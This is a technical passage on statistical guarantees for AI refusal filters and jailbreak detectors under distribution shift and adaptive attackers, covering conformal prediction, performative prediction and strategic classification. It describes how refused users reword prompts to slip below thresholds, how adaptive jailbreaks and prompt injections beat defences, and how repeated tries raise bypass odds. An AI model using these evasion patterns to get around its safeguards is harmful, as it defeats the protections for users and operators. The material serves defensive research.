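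Heinlein and colleagues compared five ways to measure the distance between distributions. They took 25 normal distributions, with means between −1 and 1 and standard deviations between 1 and 2, and found the best reference distribution for each distance. To guarantee a violation rate of at most 1% under all 25, a designer using the likelihood ratio must aim for 0.49% under the reference distribution. With total variation and two other distances, the designer must aim for zero, and with the fifth, 0.03%. The likelihood ratio did better than the others at every tolerance below about 40%, which includes any tolerance that a safety filter would use.

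However, the ratio is finite only if the reference distribution covers everything that might happen, including the extremes. The best reference distribution for the ratio had a standard deviation of 2.03, slightly wider than the widest of the 25.

In a simulated test, Heinlein and colleagues designed a controller from 1,000 disturbances spread evenly over a square. The real disturbances came only from four corner regions that made up a quarter of the square, so disturbances in those regions were four times as likely as in the sample. This raised the theoretical limit on the average violation rate from about 0.2% (2/1,001) to 0.8%. The rates they measured over 800 repetitions were slightly below the theoretical limits.

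An operator can use the same idea when choosing a red team's prompts. Suppose there are ten known kinds of attack, and the operator draws each with equal probability for the calibration sample. In any future mix of these ten, each kind is at most ten times as likely as in the sample, so Γ is at most 10. Certifying a 0.1% miss rate on the even mix takes 2,995 requests and gives a 1% limit for every mix of the ten. The limit does not cover an eleventh kind of attack, or changes to the attacks within one kind.

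### How large real shifts can be

In *Beyond AUROC* (November 2026), Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues measured what happens when a threshold set on curated prompts is applied to real traffic. They tested four jailbreak detectors that examine a language model's internal activity instead of only the text of the prompt, and a simpler baseline that flags improbable text. They ran each one with four chat models (two versions of Llama, plus Mistral and Vicuna, all fairly small and old) on twelve families of published jailbreaks.

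Researchers set every threshold for 5% false refusals on 200 prompts from Dolly, a collection of carefully written instructions. They then measured false refusals on 500 harmless prompts from each of two collections of real chatbot use, ToxicChat and WildChat. One detector, MTK, compares a prompt's internal traces with those of 1,600 reference prompts. With Llama-2, MTK's false-refusal rate stayed close to 5% on held-out Dolly prompts. On ToxicChat, its rate ranged from 11.6% to 27.2%, depending on the chat model.

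The corrections above imply that a shift causing a rise from 5% to 27.2% has η of at least 22% and Γ of at least 5.4. An operator who had allowed for Γ = 3 would have expected at most 15%.

Chance doesn't explain the result. With only 200 calibration prompts, some thresholds will miss their target by luck, but Tehabsim and colleagues calculate that a rate above about 9% would be surprising if the prompts were exchangeable. Most combinations of detector and chat model exceeded that rate, and on WildChat, 19 of 20 exceeded 5%. MTK also did better when calibrated on an equally small sample from ToxicChat, so the source of the prompts mattered more than their number. MTK's reference prompts also included other Dolly prompts, so new Dolly prompts got unusually low scores and the threshold came out too low.

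Recalibrating on about 1,000 ToxicChat prompts fixed most of the false refusals, but at the new thresholds the detectors generally caught far fewer attacks. With Llama-2, MTK's average detection rate across the twelve families fell from 96.5% to 57.0%. The table gives MTK's results for all four chat models:

| Chat model | False refusals on ToxicChat, Dolly threshold | False refusals after recalibration | Attacks caught after recalibration | Attacks caught with a 1% target |
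|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 | 23.6% | 5.4% | 57.0% | 12.5% |
| Llama-3 | 11.6% | 3.2% | 74.2% | 17.4% |
| Mistral | 27.2% | 4.8% | 60.8% | 16.0% |
| Vicuna | 25.2% | 4.2% | 55.4% | 36.9% |

At the 1% target, no combination of internal detector and chat model caught more than 41.6% of attacks on average.

The averages also hide some types of attack that a detector almost never caught. One type, called SAA, adds a template and an optimized string of text to a harmful request. After recalibration at 5%, MTK caught all SAA attacks with Mistral but only 11.4% with Llama-2, 2.6% with Vicuna and 0.2% with Llama-3. AUROC, the usual summary of a detector's quality, is the probability that a random attack scores higher than a random harmless prompt. It was still 0.918 for SAA on Llama-3, because the SAA prompts mostly scored higher than ordinary harmless prompts but lower than the highest-scoring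 few percent, where the threshold was.

Moving the threshold slightly can therefore change the miss rate a lot. With Llama-2, MTK caught 11.4% of SAA prompts at a false-refusal rate of 5.4%, and 100% at a false-refusal rate of 7.6%.

An update that improves detection of one kind of attack can raise the miss rate on others. Tehabsim and colleagues replaced 200 of MTK's malicious reference prompts with ones shaped like SAA. With Llama-3, detection of SAA rose from 0.2% to 100%, but average detection of the other eleven families fell from 78.5% to 72.7%. With Mistral, the change lowered detection of SAA and reduced detection of the other families from 47.2% to 9.5%.

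The attackers in this experiment used published prompts and did not try to evade the detectors, so real coverage could be worse. But "caught" refers to attack prompts, many of which might have done no harm. When the researchers checked 40 replies that an automatic judge had labelled harmful, only three met a stricter test of whether someone could act on them.

### Reweighting the calibration sample

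An operator who knows how the mix has changed can use *weighted conformal prediction* instead of assuming the worst. *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift* (Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues, 2019) introduced this method, which weights each calibration case in proportion to how much more common it has become.

Let w(x) be the probability of a harmful request x in the new traffic divided by its probability in the old. For a new request x with risk score s, the operator computes

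p = (sum of w(xᵢ) over calibration requests with Sᵢ ≤ s, plus w(x)) / (sum of w(xᵢ) over all calibration requests, plus w(x))

The filter lets the request through if p ≤ α and refuses it otherwise. If every weight is 1, p is the ordinary conformal p-value.

To see why this works, suppose we have n+1 harmful requests and don't know which one is new. Each would be equally likely to be the new one if the mix of requests hadn't changed, but after a shift, the probability that request i is the new one is proportional to w(xᵢ). The filter misses the new request only if that request is among the lowest-scoring requests whose combined share of the weight is at most α. The probability of that is at most α, a guarantee that holds on average.

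For example, suppose the calibration sample has 80 plain harmful requests and 20 that hide the request in a role-play. In the new traffic, the shares are 40% and 60%. A plain request then has weight 0.4/0.8 = 0.5 and a role-play has weight 0.6/0.2 = 3. The five lowest scores, 0.22, 0.27, 0.31, 0.34 and 0.38, all belong to role-plays, and the next five, 0.41, 0.44, 0.46, 0.49 and 0.52, belong to plain requests. With α = 10%:

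| Weights | Threshold for role-plays | Threshold for plain requests | Miss rate on the new mix |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.52 | 0.52 | 17% |
| Correct | 0.31 | 0.34 | 6% |
| Based on a 30% share of role-plays | 0.44 | 0.44 | 15.5% |

The miss rates are based on the assumption that the sample is typical of each kind of request. With the correct weights, role-plays get a lower threshold than plain requests because a new request's own weight counts towards p.

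In the last row, the weights are wrong. The operator noticed that role-plays were becoming more common but expected 30% instead of 60%, and the miss rate stayed well above the target. Weighted conformal prediction gives a valid rule for the mix the operator assumed, so by the total variation correction, the average miss rate is at most α + η if the real mix is within η of the assumed one. Here η is 30%, so the limit is 40%, and the actual rate was much lower.

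With only two kinds of request, the operator could calibrate a separate threshold for each instead of using weights. Each kind would then have an average miss rate of at most 10%, and so would any mix of the two. Weights become useful when requests don't fall into a few recognizable groups.

Tibshirani and colleagues tested the method on 1,503 measurements of noise from aircraft wing sections. Their prediction intervals were supposed to contain the true value 90% of the time. They created a shift by resampling the test data with known weights, and average coverage over 5,000 random splits fell from 90.2% to 82.2%. Weighting restored it to 90.8%, though coverage varied more from one split to another, because weighting reduces the effective sample size. A common formula for that size is

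(sum of the weights)² / (sum of the squared weights)

In the role-play example it gives 100²/200 = 50, so the 100 requests are worth about 50.

Real operators don't know the correct weights, but Tibshirani and colleagues show how to estimate them. They train a classifier to tell old cases from new ones and use its odds that a case is new as the weight. This needs no labels for the new cases, and in the test it gave 91.0% coverage. The method does assume that only the mix of cases has changed, and that the relation between a case and its label is the same as before. (*Label shift* is the opposite situation, where the classes change in frequency but not in content. For that, *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* builds the weights from the class frequencies instead.)

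Weights are likely to be much harder to estimate for text than for wing sections, which have only five measured features. Even for wing sections, one type of classifier sometimes gave a 100% probability that a case was new, which makes the weight infinite, so the researchers capped the probability at 99%. If 0.1% of requests are harmful, 10,000 new requests contain about ten harmful ones. A classifier trained on them will learn how harmless traffic has changed but almost nothing about the attacks. And if a new trick never occurs in the calibration sample, reweighting that sample can't account for it.

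### Giving recent cases more weight

Operators often suspect that traffic is drifting without knowing how. Barber, Candès and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Prediction Beyond Exchangeability*, let them choose weights between 0 and 1 in advance, usually with the most recent cases weighted most heavily. The rule is the same as before, except that the new case always has weight 1. The average miss rate is then at most

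α + Σ wᵢdᵢ / (1 + Σ wᵢ)

Here dᵢ is the total variation distance between the distributions of the whole sequence of cases and the same sequence with case i and the new case swapped. If the cases are independent, dᵢ is at most twice the distance between the distributions of case i and the new case.

This is far less demanding than requiring that the whole sequence could be shuffled unnoticed. In a slowly drifting stream, a full shuffle would be obvious, but swapping two noisy cases might be undetectable. If the cases are exchangeable, every dᵢ is zero and the original guarantee holds in full. Barber and colleagues point out that the 2019 method lacks this property, because weights estimated from the cases can be wrong even when nothing has changed.

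Suppose the distribution of harmful requests moves by at most 0.01% in total variation from each request to the next. With 1,000 equally weighted requests, the formula adds as much as 10 percentage points to the miss rate. If each request instead has 0.99 times the weight of the one after it, the formula adds only about 2 points. But this makes the effective sample smaller. The weights now total about 99, so α can't be much below 1% without the filter refusing everything. Using 0.9 instead of 0.99 would reduce the added amount to 0.18 points but raise the lowest usable α to 10%.

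Ordinary conformal prediction fell far below its 90% target over a long stretch of Australian electricity-use records, while the weighted version stayed close to the target. *Non-Exchangeable Conformal Risk Control* (2023) extends the same result to losses other than a simple error.

The formula still contains distances that nobody can determine from the calibration data. It is also less useful when requests change suddenly, because even the most recent cases are out of date on the first day of a new jailbreak.

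### Moving the threshold after each error

Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, drop the attempt to describe the shift and correct the threshold as errors occur. For a refusal filter, the cases would be harmful requests in order of arrival. The operator keeps a working target a, which starts at some value a₁, and sets the threshold for request j by the conformal rule with aⱼ in place of α. After each request, the working target changes:

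aⱼ₊₁ = aⱼ + γ(α − errⱼ)

errⱼ is 1 if the filter missed the request and 0 if it caught it, and γ is a step size. A miss makes the filter stricter, and a catch makes it slightly more lenient. After T harmful requests, the share missed differs from α by at most

(max(a₁, 1−a₁) + γ) / (γT)

The proof first shows that a always stays between −γ and 1+γ. If a falls below 0, the filter refuses everything, so it can't miss and a must rise. If a goes above 1, the filter lets everything through and a must fall. The changes in a add up to γ × (αT − number of misses). Since a can't have moved far, the number of misses must be close to αT.

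The guarantee needs no assumption about where the requests come from. Gibbs and Candès applied the method to forecasts of stock market volatility, with a 90% coverage target. They tried 12 stocks and show results for four, which they chose because a fixed method clearly failed on them. For Fannie Mae in the 2008 financial crisis, the fixed method's intervals missed the actual volatility, while the adaptive method's coverage stayed within the range expected from chance.

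But the guarantee is for a long-run average, and when harms are rare, that average has to cover a very large number of requests. With α = 1%, a₁ = α and the paper's step size of 0.005, the limit is 199/T. The operator therefore needs 19,900 harmful requests to be sure that the share missed is below 2%. If 0.1% of traffic is harmful, that takes about 20 million requests in total.

The threshold can also swing sharply on the way. At these settings, one miss halves the working target from 1% to about 0.5%, and undoing that takes 99 catches. Three misses in a row push the target below zero, and the filter then refuses everything until about 97 more harmful requests have arrived, which is roughly 97,000 requests on the same traffic. A smaller step would prevent this but make the filter slower to respond.

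Later work improves the method's short-term behavior. *Conformal Inference for Online Prediction with Arbitrary Distribution Shifts* (2022) gives limits for shorter periods, and the operator doesn't need to know the size of the shift. *Online conformal inference with retrospective adjustment for faster adaptation to distribution shift* (2025) revises the errors computed for past cases so that the intervals adapt sooner. It doesn't change how the working target is updated, so the long-run guarantee still holds. According to *The cost of enforcing long-run coverage* (2026), steps that shrink at a suitable rate also preserve this guarantee for bounded scores, and they let the threshold settle if the cases are i.i.d.

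For a safety filter, the bigger obstacle is observing errⱼ. A stock forecaster sees the actual price the next day, but when a filter refuses a request, its operator never learns what the answer would have led to, and usually not even whether the request was harmful. When the filter lets a harmful request through, the harm may surface months later or never.

If the operator knows which refused requests were harmful but discovers only one miss in five, the update holds the rate of discovered misses at 1%, and the true miss rate settles at about 5%. If the operator runs the update on all traffic and counts every refusal as a success, the update controls the overall harm rate instead of the miss rate. In that case, if 0.1% of requests are harmful and α is 1%, the filter becomes more lenient until it refuses nothing.

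Operators can avoid both problems by having people label a random sample of all requests, including the refused ones, and using only that sample to update the threshold. At a harm rate of 0.1%, people must label about 1,000 requests for each harmful one they find.

### When no threshold can meet the target

Kotte tested fixed and adaptive thresholds on systems that release an AI model's output when its reliability score is high enough. In 16 runs, Kotte calibrated the thresholds on one dataset and tested them on another, moving from news text to social media or Wikipedia, and from trivia questions to questions typed into Google. The target was an average loss of at most 10% among released outputs. Both kinds of threshold missed this target in 14 of the 16 runs, and the adaptive one did so at all seven step sizes tried. In the few runs that met the target, the system released almost nothing.

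In these transfers, the average loss over all outputs was between 40% and 84% on the new datasets. By the minimum derived earlier, any valid rule would have had to withhold at least a third of the outputs, and over 80% in the worst case, however the calibration sample was reweighted.

The adaptive results need care because the published update appears to move the threshold in the wrong direction. The system releases an output when its score is at or above the threshold, but the update lowers the threshold after a large loss, so the system then releases more. In one run, it released 99% of outputs, with an average loss of 53%. Kotte also reports that adaptation helped when data changed gradually, cutting the number of runs that missed the target from 15 of 25 to one, but the apparent error makes that result hard to interpret.

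A corrected update would probably still have missed the target. It would hold the overall harm rate, which is the average loss over all outputs with withheld ones counted as zero, near 10%. If the system released only a fifth of its outputs, the impurity, which is the average loss among released outputs, could be 50%.

Kotte's alternative is a monitor that checks many candidate thresholds at once. For each threshold, it keeps an upper limit on the average loss of all past outputs whose scores reached that threshold, whether or not the system released them. The limits hold at every moment with a chosen confidence, however the data drift. The monitor releases an output only if its score reaches a threshold whose limit is within the target. In all 16 runs, it withheld every output and so never missed the target. On easier streams, it released 388 of 600 structured records with no errors under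 a 10% target, and 3,338 of 3,453 name-extraction outputs at an average loss of 25.8% under a 40% target.

The monitor needs a label for every output, including withheld ones. Without labels for withheld outputs, a system that has stopped releasing anything can't determine when it is safe to start again. Kotte argues that no method can work without these labels, because an adversary could make the first released output wrong. But the same adversary would defeat a system with full labels, so this argument doesn't show that the labels for withheld outputs are necessary.

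Even with full labels, the monitor can be slow to react to a sudden change. Its limits apply to the average loss over all past outputs, so a good record delays its response. After 10,000 outputs with an average loss of 2%, it could release several hundred completely wrong ones in a row before a 10% limit stopped it.

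## Attackers who respond to the filter

The corrections for a changing mix of requests assume that the mix would have changed in the same way under any threshold. But a filter can change the mix, because someone who gets a refusal may reword the request and try again, and other people may copy whatever works.

Let P_old and P_new be the distributions of harmful requests before and after the operator installs a new threshold t. The calibration sample comes from P_old, so the guarantee bounds P_old(S < t). The operator needs a bound on P_new(S < t), but the proof doesn't relate the two. Suppose the bound is 1%, and one in four people who are refused reword the request until it scores below t. Counting each person's last attempt, the miss rate is 1% + 0.25 × 99%, or about 26%.

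Testing a language model's defences only against fixed attacks can give misleading results. *A Layered Input-Output Defense for Open-Weight Language Models under Adaptive Jailbreak Attack* (2026) compares defences on 300 harmful requests to a small Llama model. Fixed prompts succeeded 8.0% of the time against a reminder of the model's safety duties and 7.0% against a method that marks untrusted text, a difference easily explained by chance. When the attacker adapted to each defence, the rates rose to 16.3% and 31.3%, respectively. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) reports adaptive success rates of up to 50% against agent defences that had done well on fixed attacks. That comparison probably exaggerates the gap between fixed and adaptive attacks, because the fixed attacks covered 420 cases and the adaptive ones only a subset of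 40 vulnerable cases.

### People who know the rule

*Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) introduced a theory of this problem with an example about school admissions. The number of books in a household predicts a child's success at school, but if a school used that number to choose pupils, parents could buy books without reading them.

"Strategic Classification" describes a game between two players. Jury publishes a classifier, and Contestant sees it and may change the input before Jury classifies it. Each change has a cost. Acceptance is worth 1 to Contestant and rejection −1, so Contestant makes a change only if it turns a rejection into an acceptance and its cost is less than 2. Jury wants the classifier's answer on the changed input to match the true label of the original.

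Jury can do this by anticipating the change. Suppose acceptance is worth the price of 40 books, and the school wants families that started with at least 50. It can set the bar just below 90. Families with 50 books will buy the rest, and for families with clearly fewer the purchase isn't worth it. (The families that the school wanted all along now have to buy books too.)

Hardt and colleagues give an efficient method for finding a nearly optimal classifier when costs have a simple form, such as the price of extra books. For general costs, even approximating the best classifier is NP-hard, so probably no efficient method exists. On spam from a Brazilian social network, their classifier beat a standard one when spammers adapted even slightly, and it still worked well despite considerable errors in the assumed costs.

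But Jury requires a rough estimate of how difficult or damaging each change would be for the attacker. A spammer who removes a link to malware always loses something, because the message no longer serves its purpose, whereas rewording a prompt can take almost no effort. Keeping the filter secret helps only for a while, because outsiders can learn about a classifier from its decisions. *Strategic Classification in the Dark* (2021) studies what happens when people estimate an unpublished classifier from examples.

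### Retraining on a moving distribution

*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) assumes only that each deployed model produces some distribution of cases and that similar models produce similar distributions. It doesn't model anyone's costs. In the paper, a prediction is *performative* if it influences what it predicts. For example, a bank that expects a borrower to default may charge a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely.

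A model is *performatively stable* if it is the best choice for the distribution it produces, so retraining on data from that distribution would give the same model again. A model is *performatively optimal* if it does at least as well on the distribution it produces as any other model would on its own. The two can differ, and *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) gives an example in which retraining settles on the worst available model. An operator therefore can't assume that a threshold is good just because it has stopped moving.

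Changing the model changes the data, which then call for another model. Whether retraining settles depends on the strength of this feedback. Let ρ be an upper limit on the size of each change in the model relative to the previous one. If ρ is below 1, the changes shrink by at least that factor every round, and retraining converges to a single stable model. If ρ is 1 or more, retraining can go back and forth forever. In an example from Perdomo and colleagues, the outcome is 0 whenever the prediction is at least ½ and 1 whenever it is lower, so retraining alternates between predicting 1 and 0. Anagnostides, Chauhan and colleagues (2026), in *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction*, prove that when ρ is even slightly above 1, finding an approximately stable model can be as hard as finding a Nash equilibrium in a general game, for which no efficient method is known.

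The theory also assumes that a model produces the same distribution every time it is deployed. Attackers learn, so a filter redeployed after six months will probably face different attacks.

### A scenario program that changes its own data

*Performative Scenario Optimization* (Zhu and Han, 2026) adds this feedback to the scenario approach. Let x be the numbers that define a filter and P_x the distribution of cases while x is in use. The best response to x is the filter with the lowest objective value among those whose failure rate on cases from P_x would be at most ε. A *performative solution* is a filter that is its own best response, so its failure rate is at most ε on the cases that result from its own use.

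Zhu and Han search for such a filter by repeating a cycle:

1. deploy the current filter x,
2. draw n independent cases from P_x,
3. solve the scenario program for those cases, and
4. deploy the solution and start again with a larger n.

The paper describes the method as model-free because the designer needs only samples and no theory of how attackers behave. However, the convergence proof relies on strong assumptions about attackers.

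- Changing the filter by a small amount changes any failure probability by at most L_P times that amount.
- The cost is strongly convex (curved like a bowl), and every distribution has exactly one best response.
- Some single filter meets the tolerance with room to spare under every distribution that any filter could provoke.
- Moving the filter by some distance moves the best response by at most K times that distance, with K below 1.

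The last condition means that the environment reacts weakly enough, as with ρ above. Each exact cycle then multiplies the remaining distance to the solution by at most K. K grows with L_P, and a designer can't determine either number without knowing how attackers would react to filters that nobody has deployed.

The third assumption is stronger than it looks. If only misses count as failures, a filter that refuses everything satisfies it. If wrongful refusals count too, the assumption requires one fixed filter that already handles every possible reaction from attackers, and the designer could deploy that filter without any cycle.

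The proofs also have gaps. Zhu and Han use Kakutani's fixed-point theorem to show that a performative solution exists, but they don't check that each set of best responses is convex, as the theorem requires. Assuming a unique best response fixes this. They then derive K from an inequality that limits the squared distance between two best responses, so the responses could move in proportion to the square root of the filter's movement. For small movements, the square root is far larger than the movement itself, so the argument doesn't establish any K. The convergence theorem for exact best responses still holds if one assumes that K exists and is below 1.

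Another problem with the sampled version is that the scenario solution becomes too cautious as n grows. Zhu and Han assume that it approaches the best response for tolerance ε, but their program satisfies every sampled case. *Data-driven Decision Making with Probabilistic Guarantees (Part 1)* (2019) explains that the violation probability of such a solution falls well below ε, toward zero, as the sample grows. With 9,999 requests, for example, a single refusal threshold would have an average miss rate of 0.01% under the sampled distribution, whatever ε the designer wanted. Discarding a share of the samples close to ε, which their procedure doesn't do, would fix this.

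### What the bound covers after deployment

Within one cycle, Zhu and Han apply the violation theorem correctly. With confidence 1−β, the new filter y fails on at most a share ε of cases from P_x, where x is the *previous* filter. Deploying y replaces P_x with P_y. By their own continuity assumption,

failure rate of y under P_y ≤ ε + L_P × (distance between x and y)

Suppose x and y are thresholds, ε is 1% and L_P is 0.5. If the threshold moves by 0.1, the failure rate after deployment could be as high as 6%. If it moves by 0.01, the rate could reach 1.5%, so an operator who must stay within 1% has to certify a rate of 0.5%. When r = 0, that takes 598 harmful requests instead of 299.

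The extra term disappears only when the filter stops changing, so the guarantee after deployment depends on convergence as well as on the sample. Filters deployed before then have only the weaker guarantee, and users and attackers encounter those filters first.

### The sign error in the guardrail example

Zhu and Han illustrate the method with a filter against jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards. The filter takes a prompt's embedding ξ, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and computes the weighted sum ⟨w, ξ⟩ using a list of weights w. A high sum means the prompt is classed as benign, so the scale is the reverse of a risk score. The label y is +1 for a benign prompt and −1 for a malicious one. The filter succeeds on a prompt if the margin y⟨w, ξ⟩ is at least 1, and the designer wants the smallest weights that achieve this for all but a share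 ε of prompts.

Attackers see the filter and reword their prompts. In the paper's formula, an embedding that starts at ξ₀ moves to ξ₀ + yαw, where α is a positive number that sets how far it moves. Since y² = 1, the new margin is

y⟨w, ξ⟩ = y⟨w, ξ₀⟩ + α‖w‖²

The added term is never negative, so the response makes prompts easier to classify. A malicious prompt has y = −1 and moves away from the benign side. An attacker who wanted to get past the filter would move to ξ₀ + αw, which lowers the margin by α‖w‖². By contrast, the loan applicants simulated by Perdomo and colleagues do act in their own interest, changing their details to lower their predicted risk of default.

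A version with one number per prompt shows why the sign matters. Put every benign prompt at +1 and every malicious one at −1, so that the first filter has weight 1. Then let the attackers respond, find the smallest weight that works, and repeat:

| Round | As written, α = 0.3 | Real evasion, α = 0.2 | Real evasion, α = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0.77 | 1.25 | 1.43 |
| 2 | 0.81 | 1.33 | 1.75 |
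| 3 | 0.80 | 1.36 | 2.11 |
| 4 | 0.81 | 1.38 | 2.71 |
| 5 | 0.81 | 1.38 | 5.38 |
| 6 | 0.81 | 1.38 | no filter works |

With the formula as written, the weight settles for every positive α. With real evasion it settles only if α is at most 0.25. Above that, each stricter filter provokes a larger move, until the malicious prompts cross to the benign side and no weight can separate them. (Zhu and Han also assume that the size of the move levels off as the weights grow. If it could never reach 1 here, the weight would settle after all.)

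The general theorems don't use this formula, so the sign doesn't affect them. But the case study was the evidence that the cycle settles when attackers respond to the filter, and with the formula as written, its attackers help the filter. Zhu and Han report that the weights quickly approached a fixed point, but they give no miss rates that could show which way the simulated attackers moved. The 1−ε requirement also covers benign and malicious prompts together, so if malicious prompts are rare enough, a filter could meet it and miss them all.

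### Recalibrating as attackers adapt

An operator can keep collecting new samples as the distribution shifts. *Self-Evolving Defense* (2026) found that a guard that stopped nearly all fixed attacks failed in about one episode in three once the attacker adapted, and it argues for updating defences continually. *Beyond Aggregate Risk* (2026), which calibrates thresholds for the tool calls of AI agents, shows that labelled samples from a new attack family restore the guarantee for that family. Like the original guarantee, the restored one covers only attacks on the filter that was running when the operator collected the samples.

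Mahrous and Di Pietro (2026), in *Conformal Prediction at Performative Equilibrium*, calculate how much more data an operator needs because of this feedback. They define L as a limit on how far the data distribution moves, in total variation, for each unit of change in the model. An error of size δ in the first round changes the data, which adds an error of up to Lδ, then L²δ and so on, for a total of up to δ/(1−L). To offset this, the operator needs estimates that are 1/(1−L) times as precise, and the required sample size grows with the square of the precision. That means about four times as much data at L = 0.5 and about 100 times as much at L = 0.9. At L = 1 or above, no method can guarantee the target in every such environment unless it sometimes gives an uninformative answer, such as a prediction that allows every outcome. L depends on the units used to measure changes to the model,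 so the limit of 1 applies only on the scale used in the proof. The theory assumes that the data change in response to the prediction model and not the calibrated cut-off, so it doesn't directly cover an operator who changes only the threshold.

Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Performative Risk Control*, do study a reacting threshold. For a refusal filter, their method would start by refusing everything and then raise the threshold in small steps. At each step the operator samples requests under the current threshold t and moves to the highest t′ for which

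measured miss rate at t′ + allowance for chance + τ × (t′ − t) ≤ α

The last term on the left accounts for how attackers react to the move. If τ is at least as large as the true strength of that reaction, every threshold along the way stays within α with the chosen confidence. This guarantee is better than Zhu and Han's because it covers each filter under the distribution that filter produces.

The method needs a lot of data. With 2,000 harmful requests per step, up to 100 steps and 90% overall confidence, the simplest allowance for chance is 4.4 percentage points, which rules out a 1% target. Li and colleagues used a sharper allowance in their own simulation of credit applicants who could lower their risk scores by 0.3. The method stayed within its limit, but the limit was loose. Half the applicants were bad risks, and the limit allowed automatically approved bad risks to make up 30% of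 all applicants, so the method could miss 60% of the bad risks.

The value of τ must come from outside the data, and attackers have a reason to make it look small. They could hold back a new trick while the operator is raising the threshold and use it afterwards. Adaptive conformal inference doesn't need τ, but it controls only a long-run average and depends on the operator finding out about misses.

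### Bounds for a defined set of changes

The operator can instead set a threshold that allows for the worst response within a stated limit. Suppose no rewording can lower a harmful request's risk score by more than b. The operator calibrates a threshold t on unmodified requests and deploys t − b. A reworded request scores below t − b only if the original scored below t, so the certified miss rate still holds, even if attackers know exactly how the filter works. *Distributed Interactive Conformal Prediction for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) uses a similar allowance for groups of interacting machines, where changing the safety margin changes the machines' behavior and therefore their future scores.

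Keeping the same miss rate when attackers can lower their scores causes more false refusals. For the normally distributed scores from earlier, with averages four standard deviations apart and a 5% miss rate, false refusals rise from 0.9% to 3.2% if attackers can lower a score by half a standard deviation, and to 8.8% if they can lower it by a full one.

Nobody can prove a useful value of b for free text, because a small rewording may change a neural network's score by any amount. A list of specific rewrites is more practical. The operator applies every rewrite on the list to each calibration request, keeps the lowest score for each request, and sets the threshold from those scores. The scenario bound then limits the chance that at least one listed version of a new harmful request gets through. This takes no more harmful requests than before, although the filter has to score each one many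 times. It is the strongest of these guarantees against an attacker who studies the filter, but it covers only the listed rewrites.

### Claims about particular attackers

If the operator can't limit the changes, it can only limit the claim. *Local Sparsity Enables Unsupervised LLM Safety Detection* (2026) does this for a detector of unsafe prompts. On each of two models, an adaptive attack succeeded on more than nine in ten of 50 harmful tasks. The detector flagged none of them, although the attack wasn't aimed at the detector. The paper therefore claims only to detect new unsafe prompts from people who aren't adapting to the detector.

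A developer can make a broader claim by hiring people to attack the deployed filter and reporting the results. Cunningham and colleagues compared four versions of their classifiers by the number of serious vulnerabilities that red-teamers found per thousand queries and the average number of hours it took to find one. They excluded queries from users whom the classifiers refused 5% of the time or less, because some people in the bounty programme might not have been attacking the classifiers. Each figure describes one group's results against one version. Extending these results to other attackers requires the attacker-pool argument, with all its difficulties.

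The figures go out of date when the filter changes. After the main red-teaming exercise, Sharma and colleagues built an improved version of their classifiers and tested it on prompts from that exercise. It let through fewer attacks than the original, but the red-teamers had written those prompts to beat the original, so Sharma and colleagues warn that the results "may not be fully representative."

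## Rare harms and individual requests

Even if the calibration sample represents real traffic perfectly and no attacker adapts to the filter, some harms are too rare to estimate from any sample of practical size. A limit that holds on average across requests may also provide little information about a particular one.

### Sample size and rarity

With no misses in the sample and 95% confidence, the formula for a single threshold requires about 3/ε harmful requests, because ln 0.05 is about −3. Reducing the tolerance ε tenfold therefore takes ten times as many requests. The last column assumes that 0.1% of traffic is harmful and that the operator finds harmful requests by labelling random traffic.

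| Tolerance | Harmful requests, 95% confidence | Harmful requests, β = 10⁻⁶ | Requests to label, 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 299 | 1,375 | 299,000 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 13,809 | 3 million |
| 0.01% | 29,956 | 138,149 | 30 million |
| One in a million | 3.0 million | 13.8 million | 3 billion |

Suppose an operator expects N harmful requests a year and wants to miss at most one a year on average. The tolerated miss rate is 1/N, so the sample needs about 3N harmful requests, or three years' worth. Emde and colleagues imagined a service that is allowed one forbidden response a year. If 0.1% of its requests were harmful, it would get about 315,000 harmful requests a year and would need a sample of roughly 940,000 to certify that limit.

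### Many requests and repeated tries

A miss rate of 0.1% sounds low, but over 1,000,000 harmful requests it allows 1,000 misses. Persistence helps a single attacker in the same way. If each try gets through with probability v, independently of the others, at least one of k tries succeeds with probability

1 − (1−v)ᵏ

If a system misses 1% of harmful requests, a user who makes 100 independent attempts has a 63% chance of getting at least one through. To keep that chance at 1%, the operator would have to certify a miss rate of about 0.01%, which at 95% confidence takes about 30,000 harmful test requests with no misses.

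Tries may not be independent, though, and the certified rate isn't enough to determine whether they are. A 1% miss rate could mean that every harmful request has a 1% chance of getting through each time someone sends it, or that 1% of harmful requests always get through and the rest never do. In the second case, resending a blocked request is pointless. A filter that reads only the prompt and always gives it the same score fits the second case. Language models usually pick their words partly at random, so their own refusals are closer to the first.

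*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) measured how often models gave harmful answers to 313 harmful questions, without any jailbreak. Llama-3.1-8B's single most predictable answer was harmful for 1.6% of the questions, but when 10,000 answers to each question were sampled at random, 74.0% of the questions got at least one harmful answer. For Olmo-3-7B the share rose from 0.3% to 17.9%. An automatic judge classified the answers. If it wrongly flagged one safe answer in 10,000, it would flag at least one answer to 63% of the questions even if the model were perfectly safe. Olmo's much lower figure suggests that the judge's error rate isn't generally that high, but it may be higher on one model's answers than on another's.

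### How bad a miss is

A miss rate also counts every miss equally. Suppose 90% of harmful requests are minor, with a severity of 1, 9.9% are serious, with a severity of 100, and 0.1% are catastrophic, with a severity of 10,000. Two filters each miss 1% of harmful requests. Filter A misses only minor ones, while filter B misses some minor ones and all the catastrophic ones. The average missed severity per harmful request is 0.01 for filter A and about 10 for filter B. A random sample of 1,000 harmful requests has a 37% chance of containing no catastrophic ones, in which case it can't reveal this difference.

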